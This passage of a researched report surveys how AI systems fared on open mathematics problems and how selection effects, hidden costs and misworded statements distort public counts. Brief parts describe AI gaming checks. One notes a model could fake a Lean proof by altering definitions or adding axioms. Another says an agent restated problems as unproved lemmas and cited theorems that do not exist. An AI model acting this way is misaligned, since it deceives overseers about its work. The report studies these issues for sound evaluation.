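- 10 July: 55, for the cycle double cover conjecture, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture concerns networks that stay connected when any one link is removed, and states that some collection of loops covers every link exactly twice.
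- 20 July: 65, for the Jacobian conjecture, with Claude Fable 5.
- 8 September: 85 to 90, for the Navier–Stokes problem, with an OpenAI model. The problem asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down.
- 20 November: 100, for the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude.

The last two scores come from the site's published scale. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) dates the news that OpenAI's model had solved a Millennium problem to 8 September. The AI result concerns the version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026). The institute's official statement allows an answer to that version, but a breakdown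 under an outside force does not settle what happens without one. A score of 85 to 90 may therefore be somewhat generous.

The series of records shows when AI first reached each level of importance. It can't show how often AI solves problems at a given level, because a record can only rise and each one rests on a single problem. Before 11 May, no entry had scored as high as 37. Six months later, the record was held by the solution to what djbinder called arguably the most famous open problem in all of mathematics. The scores only rank problems, so the order of the steps means more than their sizes. The scale stops at 100, so no later result can extend the series.

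## Why counts of solved problems can mislead

Public tallies list the problems that AI solved and leave out the ones it failed to solve. The solved problems are also not a representative sample of all the problems people have tried. These selection effects can make AI look better or worse at mathematics than it is, and can make its abilities look more concentrated among minor problems than they are.

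In his congress lecture, Tao warned that most of the public evidence about AI's mathematical abilities did not come from controlled scientific conditions, and that the AI industry has financial reasons to seek achievements it can quote. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, sorted his complaints into four shortcomings and added a fifth, which comes last here:

- People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
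- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.
- It is unclear how much mathematicians guided the AI.
- It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and so in the AI's training data.
- Nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when AI first became able to solve them, or which models can.

### Failures that nobody reports

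Suppose a company announces that its model has solved 20 open problems. What this means depends on how many problems the company tried. The table assumes one attempt per problem, at $300 each.

| Problems attempted | Success rate | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | $375 |
| 400 | 5% | $6,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | $60,000 |

In the first case the model solves most of the problems it tries, but in the last it fails on 199 of every 200. Somebody then has to find the 20 good answers among thousands of bad ones.

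Without knowing how many problems the model tried, readers also may not be able to tell which kind it is better at. Suppose the company announces that 18 of the 20 solved problems are obscure and two are famous, but not how many of each it tried. If it tried 900 obscure problems and 10 famous ones, the model solved 2% of the obscure problems and 20% of the famous ones. If it tried 90 obscure problems and 100 famous ones, the model solved 20% of the obscure problems and 2% of the famous ones.

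Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems and, unusually, made the failures public. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives prominence to the full breakdown, on Tao's advice. Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five solutions that seemed new.

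One could accurately report this run's success rate as 31.5% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200), 1.9% (13 of 700) or 0.7% (5 of 700). The last figure is the best estimate of how often the agent solved a problem that was really open. It is slightly below Tao's January 2026 estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, that AI tools could solve one to two percent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

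### Where the problems are

Even if every failure is reported, a list of solutions can mislead, because most open problems are minor. Bloom's site had 652 unsolved problems in August 2026, and his selection for Epoch AI has 68 entries. Suppose that those 68 are important, the other 584 are ordinary, and an AI system solves 5% of the ordinary problems and 3% of the important ones (both rates are invented).

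584 × 0.05 ≈ 29 ordinary problems solved

68 × 0.03 ≈ 2 important problems solved

The system solved about 14 ordinary problems for every important one, mostly because the collection contains 8.6 ordinary problems for every important one. A system equally good at both kinds would still produce a ratio of 8.6 to 1. This system's success rate was only about 1.7 times higher on ordinary problems, but someone who saw only the solutions might conclude that it can hardly solve important ones.

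With so few important problems, chance matters too. If the system has an independent 3% chance on each of the 68, the probability that it solves none of them is 0.97⁶⁸, or about one in eight. Solving none would therefore be weak evidence that the system can't solve any.

Solved problems can therefore cluster in a count mostly because the open problems were already clustered there. However, the claim that AI's early successes were in the long tail had better support than counts. Feng and colleagues read the solutions and judged that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions.

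The counts also depend on which problems people choose to try. An autonomous system can work through hundreds of problems with little human effort, so it suits the long tail. Mathematicians who spend weeks working with an AI system usually pick a harder problem. According to The Decoder, Tao thought this partly explained why the more autonomous solutions tended to be simpler.

The problem must also be in a form that the system can use. A system that works in Lean needs a Lean statement, which is hard to write if Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn (2025) started on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. It states that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, are equal. At the time, Mathlib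 defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Combinatorics needs fewer technical definitions, so its problems are easier to state in Lean. Epoch AI requires that a program can check each answer, which has a similar effect, and it acknowledges that its benchmark leans towards combinatorics and number theory. A success rate on problems selected in these ways may not apply to the rest of mathematics.

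### "Open" problems with published answers

Sawhney and Sellke's literature search publicly embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025. Sellke had written that GPT-5 identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he did not know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

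Sellke's wording was accurate. Changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" turned ten useful literature finds into ten discoveries.

The papers were hard to find. Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the solution to problem 1043 was a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The solution to problem 515 followed from a more general 1984 theorem, whose authors mentioned neither Erdős nor his question.

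A more thorough literature search can substantially reduce a count of new solutions. Feng and colleagues at one point had nine autonomous solutions that looked new, but they ended with five. They warned that people might already have found even the remaining five years before and not thought them worth publishing. The answer to Problem 1089, one of the eight with earlier solutions, was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that Erdős had asked the question. Simple results are the most likely to be overlooked in this way, so false claims of novelty probably inflate the count of minor problems more than the count of famous ones.

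Sometimes only part of the solution is already in the literature. When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, it first said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Another result, about whether simpler groups can approximate every group, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected its announcement. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still described the result about groups as creative. Both results belong in a count of solved problems, but the count does not show how much of each solution was new.

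### Misworded problems

The other 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers were mathematically meaningless. Most relied on a reading that Erdős had not intended, often one that made the problem trivial. Usually the agent had misunderstood a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions that Bloom's site uses. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left something out.

The site's wording of problem 75 was copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. Aletheia solved the problem as written, which was not trivial, and the team learned of the mistake only by consulting outside experts.

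Problem 124 attracted much more publicity. In November 2025 Aristotle proved it in Lean, and Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute". Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reported Tao's observation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the question a consequence of a known result. Bloom explained in Nguyễn's thread that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Aristotle solved the easier one, which came from two fairly obscure 1997 problem collections, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom considered the solved version about as hard as a competition problem. He doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously in the decades it had been open, and said he had just written it on the site and moved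 on.

Mistakes also arise when people translate a problem into Lean. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit of Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems stated in Lean. Problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle that a set of points can form. The library's version used signed areas, which can be negative, and let a triangle use the same point twice, which makes its area zero. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes translation errors from cases where the original wording lacks detail or is wrong. Comparing the Lean code only with the original wording will not reveal a mistake in the original.

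Many problems also have several parts or variants, and solving one of these can look like solving the whole problem. According to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

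### Old results with new dates

A count of solved problems can rise faster than AI improves if people record old solutions late. The solution to problem 1043 dates from 1961, but a count over time based on the statuses on Bloom's site shows it as progress in the AI era. As AI got better at finding old papers, more problems were marked as solved without any new mathematics.

The count of resolved problems also rises when a problem is added to the list with its solution. According to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the count rose by 33 in April 2026, and 11 of those were such additions.

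Delays in publication also obscure when problems were solved. Aletheia worked from 2 to 9 December 2025, but the team waited until late January to publish so that it could finish checking. In the meantime, other people solved some of the same problems with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, so dating the results by announcement would put them in the wrong order.

### Hidden help and hidden cost

Human ideas can enter a solution without anyone typing a hint. Feng and colleagues list problem 205 among the fully autonomous solutions, but note that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument resembles a heuristic one by Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's site, in the discussion of that problem. It is unclear whether the model had access to van Doorn's argument. Many people who get results from AI are good mathematicians, and unless they publish their prompts, outsiders can't tell how much they steered it.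 Totals can also change without any new result when the counting rules change. Epoch AI, for example, has changed its policy on when to mark a problem as solved by AI if a person and an AI system solved it together.

Costs are just as easy to understate. OpenAI put the total token cost of its ten August results at $2,000, according to Scientific American. If that covers only the successful runs, the full cost of finding the results could be far higher. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved five of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures at least once across repeated attempts. The cheapest successful attempts on those five cost about $1,600 in total, or around $320 per conjecture. All the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved conjecture.

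### Biases in the other direction

Some selection effects understate the share of minor problems. A company gets more publicity from solving a famous conjecture than from solving a problem in a footnote of an old paper, so it has more reason to announce the solution, and journalists have more reason to cover it. Some minor solutions may never be published. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that so many of the new Erdős results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, and so few from companies with stronger internal models. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced its unit distance result. Until then, the companies may have been failing, or they may have solved minor problems and seen no point in announcing them.

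Maintainers of lists can also raise the average importance of the listed problems by removing minor ones. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem from its benchmark after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. AI had already produced a solution. The removal was reasonable for a benchmark of significant problems, but a count based on the revised list omits this minor success.

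AI may also be worse at obscure problems than the lists of successes suggest, because failures on them go unreported. Aletheia failed to find anything new on more than 99% of the problems it tried, and many of those were presumably obscure. Bloom wrote in December 2025 that AI could not yet say anything new about almost all the Erdős problems. Unreported failures are harder to guess at for obscure problems than for famous ones, because people know which famous problems are still open and can assume that somebody has tried AI on them.

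The counts alone therefore can't settle whether AI's successes are more concentrated in the long tail than its abilities, or less.

### Which errors later work can correct

Experts can correct some of these errors afterwards by searching the literature, comparing the solved statement with the original question, separating full solutions from partial ones, and dating each result by when somebody found it. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their project was checking whether solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended question. Formal verification helps with neither check. Because this work is slow, counts made on the day of an announcement will tend to be too high. According to the bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Retraction Watch reported two days after OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 that the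 company had withdrawn some of the papers.

Outsiders can't reconstruct how many attempts failed, how much the work cost or how much people guided it. A company could publish this information if it kept complete records. Without such records, the only way to find a success rate is to run a new trial.

Comparing models usually requires a new trial as well. Once a solution is public, it may enter the training data of later models, so their success on the same problem is weak evidence of their ability. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a trial with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human guidance deals with every shortcoming on their list except overlap with the literature. To reduce that overlap, they chose problems with no known solution. Even then, a model might succeed by slightly changing a known method in a way everyone had missed, and experts would have to study the proof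 to tell whether it had.

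## Trials that record every attempt

Since December 2025, several teams have tried AI on fixed lists of open problems and published how many attempts failed and how many succeeded. The first trials covered whole collections, so most of the problems were minor. Before each later trial, experts chose problems they considered significant.

### A sweep of 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia tried the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Of the 212 answers that passed its own check, Feng and colleagues found 13 that correctly answered the question Erdős meant, and five of those seemed new.

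Most of the first human graders were not specialists in the relevant field, and the team had them work quickly even though they might make some mistakes. Their grading narrowed the answers to 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely. Nobody graded the 488 answers that failed Aletheia's own check, so the agent may have solved a few problems without anyone noticing.

Three of the five new answers are only partial. Problems 654, 935 and 1040 each contain several questions, and Aletheia answered one from each. It fully solved only problems 652 and 1051, and the answer to 652 follows immediately from published results. The experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

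The other eight problems already had published solutions. For five of them, Aletheia pointed to the publication. For the other three, it produced a proof, and people then found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the earlier proofs directly, but it could still have learned them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

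Jiang and colleagues point out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions found in existing literature, and the 700 are problems that the site labelled open, though nobody had checked each one to confirm that it was.

Five solutions are only weak evidence that AI's early successes were in the long tail. If a tenth of the open problems were important, roughly the share that Bloom later picked out, and AI were equally likely to solve any problem in the collection, five solutions would all miss the important problems 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The experts' reading of the solutions is stronger evidence, and it led the team to conclude that obscurity rather than difficulty had kept these problems open.

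### 353 statements in Lean

Another Google DeepMind team removed most of the human grading by working in Lean. Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, tried all 353 statements from the Erdős problems that were then in the Formal Conjectures library (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*).

The agent starts with a Lean file that contains the statement and a placeholder where the proof should be. A language model drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model revises. Many copies of the model work in parallel and share their partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks these by how promising they look, and the search mostly continues from the best. The copies can also pass small steps to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. The team stopped the search if it had produced no proof after 3,000 rounds.

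AlphaProof Nexus proved nine statements, or 2.5%, but settled only four problems without qualification. Adamczewski and Bloom explain what remains of the others:

| Erdős problem | Statements proved | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152 and 846 | One each | Nothing |
| 741 | Two | One reading of part (i) |
| 12 | Two | The third part |
| 138 | One variant | The main question |

Part (i) of problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set, the share of whole numbers that belong to it. This share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version is still open. Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved.

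The result for problem 138 is further from what Erdős wanted. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours includes k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) = 9. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. Later in the year, a different agent proved that W(k) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of 2ᵏ. Neither result settles the main question, which is whether W(k) eventually exceeds 3ᵏ, 10ᵏ and every other exponential.

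Problem 125, by contrast, is fully settled. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density. All members of A below 3ᵐ are less than half of 3ᵐ, and all members of B below 4ᵏ are less than a third of 4ᵏ. So when 3ᵐ and 4ᵏ are nearly equal, no sums lie between about five-sixths of 3ᵐ and 3ᵐ. The agent proved that the lower density is zero by using such near coincidences repeatedly to thin out the sums.

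Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. This figure excludes the cost of the 344 failures, and they acknowledge that identifying the tractable problems also took significant computation. They then ran a much simpler agent on the nine solved statements. It proved all nine, though the full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138. This comparison can't show which agent would solve more of the 353 problems, because it used only statements the full agent had already proved.

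The team also studied a random sample of the failures. The agent often reduced a problem to one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and telling it not to do this didn't help. Other partial proofs relied on supposedly published theorems that do not exist. A reader might have missed either fault in an informal proof.

The later result on problem 138 comes from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). Their agent gives a language model efficient access to Lean and lets it decide how to work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight (3.4%) of 236 statements from Formal Conjectures that the team had selected as open. Two of the eight were variants of Erdős problems, and three were conjectures about integer sequences. The agent also produced short disproofs of several statements that turned out to be mistranslated, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with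 a missing hypothesis.

### Conjectures about integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences of whole numbers and their known or suspected properties. Google's language model Gemini picked the conjectures from a list of 2,649. Its instructions were to choose problems that were non-trivial, interesting and well suited to automated proof, but not famous. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492 conjectures, or 9%.

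A few months later, ordinary language models did much better on the same conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave each model a few simple tools and up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. When Adamczewski rechecked the Claude proofs with a second program, the total fell to 144. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43%.

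Each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture raised the share resolved by about ten percentage points, with no clear plateau at $200. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent made a difference.

Successful attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 cost an average of $10. If all 345 failed attempts ran to the $50 limit, they cost $17,250 and raised the total cost per resolved conjecture to about $127, which is still very cheap for a new theorem.

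Probably few people had tried to settle these conjectures. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of them. Adamczewski also used the Lean statements unchanged, and some are probably mistranslated. Such errors tend to make a conjecture easier, so the true success rates may be somewhat lower.

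### FrontierMath Erdős: how Bloom chose the problems

Bloom had criticised people for using his whole site as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and past effort. FrontierMath Erdős is his attempt, with Adamczewski, to pick out the most interesting and difficult ones in advance. In August 2026 he went through the 652 unsolved problems and chose those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Most of these had received much attention for decades. He set no upper limit on difficulty, so some may be far beyond any current system.

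The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures from 65 problems, because one problem contributes three conjectures and another contributes two. The one with three, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture, so a proof of one would disprove the other two. Seven problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom thought one new insight might solve all seven, though they would find that surprising.

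The list also leaves out the significant problems that AI had solved before August. Bloom estimated that there were three to five of these, probably including the unit distance conjecture. The benchmark therefore measures how well AI does on the significant problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve, which are likely to be harder than average.

### FrontierMath Erdős: the runs and the scores

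Fifty of the 68 Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of papers, but no internet access or human help. To succeed, it must prove either the conjecture or its negation.

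A program called Comparator checks the result in a separate environment that the model can't alter. It verifies that the model proved exactly the original statement, using only Lean's standard axioms, and rechecks every step with Lean's core. Without these checks, a model could "solve" a problem by changing a definition or adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), disproving problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

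Attempts could exceed the budget because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

Two successes in 68 attempts give a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 10% for a model's success rate on other problems of the same kind. For a model that resolved none, the interval runs up to about 5%. But if Astra tried the same 68 problems again, it would probably resolve the same two. Across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, it solved problem 74 in all six tries and problem 126 in all four, always for under $300, and it solved no other conjecture for under that amount.

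Three of the models that scored zero also took part in the OEIS trial, with smaller budgets for each conjecture. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the full set, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resolved 43% and 44% of the sample. Both trials used fixed lists and Lean, so unreported failures can't explain the difference. This is the clearest controlled evidence that, in August 2026, AI was much better at little-studied problems than at central ones. But the lists also differ in other ways. The OEIS conjectures mostly involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, which makes them easier to handle in Lean, and Gemini had chosen them as good candidates for automated proof.

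### The five solutions and their cost

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. These attempts brought the number of resolved conjectures to five, but they did not follow the benchmark's rules, so the official score is still two.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
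| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and was probably his longest-standing open problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, so N can be as small as 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Earlier work had brought N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any positive fraction, however small, some set has N below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

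Problem 74 concerns infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable. A network is two-colourable if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins points of the same colour. Suppose that any n points of an infinite network can be made two-colourable by deleting at most f(n) of the links among them. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if f(n) grows slowly enough.

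Problem 126 concerns the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of n whole numbers. The goal is to determine how many different primes must appear among the factors of these sums. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number is at least a constant times log n. Erdős later asked for any faster-growing lower bound. Astra's best proof gives a lower bound of a constant times √n, which grows much faster than log n.

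The proof for problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline here. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture states that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. Astra's proof counts the ways to list all n points in order and then pick a later point in the list that has a link to the first one. If the network has m links, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. Then

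2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than this therefore can't be missing any such tree.

Bloom called this proof surprisingly short and elegant. He considered the solution to problem 571 the most difficult of the five. Problem 571 is about how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. In September he and Adamczewski thought mathematicians would need some time to understand how the solution relates to earlier work. An important conjecture with a long history can therefore have a short proof, and a high significance score does not mean the solution was hard to find.

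The cost of a solution depends heavily on which attempts one counts:

| Protocol | Conjectures resolved | Total cost | Cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, $300 limit | 2 | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

The first row assumes that every failed attempt stops at $300. The cost per conjecture is higher in the second row mainly because repeated attempts went to problems the model had already failed to solve. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, two to five at each, and all failed. Still, two conjectures were solved in only one of three attempts, and the team would have missed those solutions if it had stopped after a failed first attempt.

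By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures, a quarter, as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's mass release that month. This fraction is not a success rate for any model, because outsiders don't know how many attempts OpenAI made or what they cost. The benchmark's official scores count only solutions found under its own rules.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

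Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, checks answers with its own programs instead of Lean, so each problem requires an answer that is hard to find but quick to check.

One of its problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill in the grid, which is too many to try, so a solver needs an idea that narrows down the search.

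Contributors to the pilot version, which had 14 problems, also estimated how hard each one was. Their estimates of how many mathematicians had seriously tried a problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They guessed that the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need anywhere from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years to have an even chance of solving a problem, but warned that these time estimates might be no better than noise. Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the problems before the launch. The models could generally solve easier variants with known answers but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

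The benchmark has since grown to 50 problems, and AI has contributed to solving some of them. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. A day earlier it had marked a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃ as solved by humans, although AI had also helped solve it. That problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, and Epoch AI had placed it in its second-highest tier, Major Advance. One member of the team that solved it said it would probably be impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning.

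Cases like these led Epoch AI to add a "human + AI" label in September for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The number of AI solutions therefore depends partly on how solutions are labeled, especially in the higher tiers, where each one makes a large difference to the total.

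In July, Epoch AI removed the best-known problem in the benchmark's top tier (Breakthrough) because the checking program might have rejected correct answers. The problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether a given knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. Epoch AI also removed a problem about networks that, in hindsight, was not notable enough for even the lowest tier.

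Even a perfect system might not solve the whole benchmark, because some of the objects may not exist or may be too large for the checking program. Epoch AI aimed for problems with at least an 80% chance of having a solution that the program could check, but it estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems (5 to 20 of the 50) are unsolvable as posed. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this difficulty, because a model can succeed by disproving a false conjecture. The exception is a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms.

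FrontierMath: Open Problems also records failures less completely than the other trials. In June 2026 Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. AI companies can buy access to the checking programs if they agree to report any success, but Epoch AI does not mention a similar requirement to report failures. As of August, only OpenAI had bought access. The benchmark assigns each problem to a tier of significance before anyone solves it, so a solution shows that AI can solve a problem in that tier, but not how often it succeeds.

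### How the format affects the score

Scores were much higher on First Proof (2026), a very different test run by research mathematicians. It uses problems that its contributors have already solved but not published, so each is known to have a solution of moderate length. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten for a total of $36, or about $5 per solved problem. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts graded the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose.

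An earlier version of Astra had resolved only 3% of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, at about $10,000 each. The choice of problems probably explains much of this gap. Every First Proof problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages, while the Erdős conjectures had remained unsolved after decades of work and may have no short solution. A mathematician's need to prove a lemma is closer to a First Proof problem, so the low score on famous conjectures is weak evidence of how useful AI is in everyday research.

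The requirement to write proofs in Lean also explains part of the gap. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, particularly if the argument relies on published theorems that Mathlib lacks. A model that found the unit distance proof would almost certainly have scored zero under a $300 limit, because the formal version runs to 1.2 million lines of Lean. FrontierMath Erdős and the other Lean-based trials may therefore substantially underestimate what AI can do. They also give no credit for partial progress, such as a proof that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, which mathematicians might regard as nearly all there is to say about the conjecture.

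Like the Erdős tallies, FrontierMath Erdős mainly covers number theory and combinatorics, and a model that does well there may do worse in fields that depend on building new theories. The choice of the 68 problems also depends on one expert's taste. Bloom called it very personal and subjective, and expected every mathematician interested in Erdős problems to make a different list. Testing models on another specialist's list under the same rules would show how much the score depends on who chooses the problems.

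## Large collections of results released by AI companies

OpenAI tries its models on open research problems while it is still developing them. In 2026 it published two batches of successes, ten results on 1 August and 372 on 6 October. Both include problems that specialists had long regarded as central, which is strong evidence against the view that AI succeeds only on the long tail of less prominent problems. It is harder to estimate from these batches how often AI succeeds, because OpenAI chose the problems itself.

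### The ten results of August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the August results "a selection". An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that the Lean proofs had no gaps.

| Field | Result |
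|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | Tighter upper bounds on how densely equal balls can fill space |
| Coding theory | Exponentially better limits on the size of error-correcting codes |
| Group theory | A "non-sofic" group, one that finite structures cannot approximate |
| Operator algebras | A disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain groups are determined by their von Neumann algebras |
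| Arithmetic circuit complexity | New lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum complexity | A proof that the chance of winning many parallel rounds of a two-player quantum game falls exponentially |
| Lattice cryptography | A proof that even roughly approximating the nearest point of a lattice is hard |
| Convex geometry | A proof of Ehrhart's conjecture on the largest convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point |
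| Extremal combinatorics | A faster-growing lower bound for multicolour triangle Ramsey numbers (Erdős problem 183) |
| Extremal combinatorics | Answers to two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns (Erdős problems 146 and 180) |

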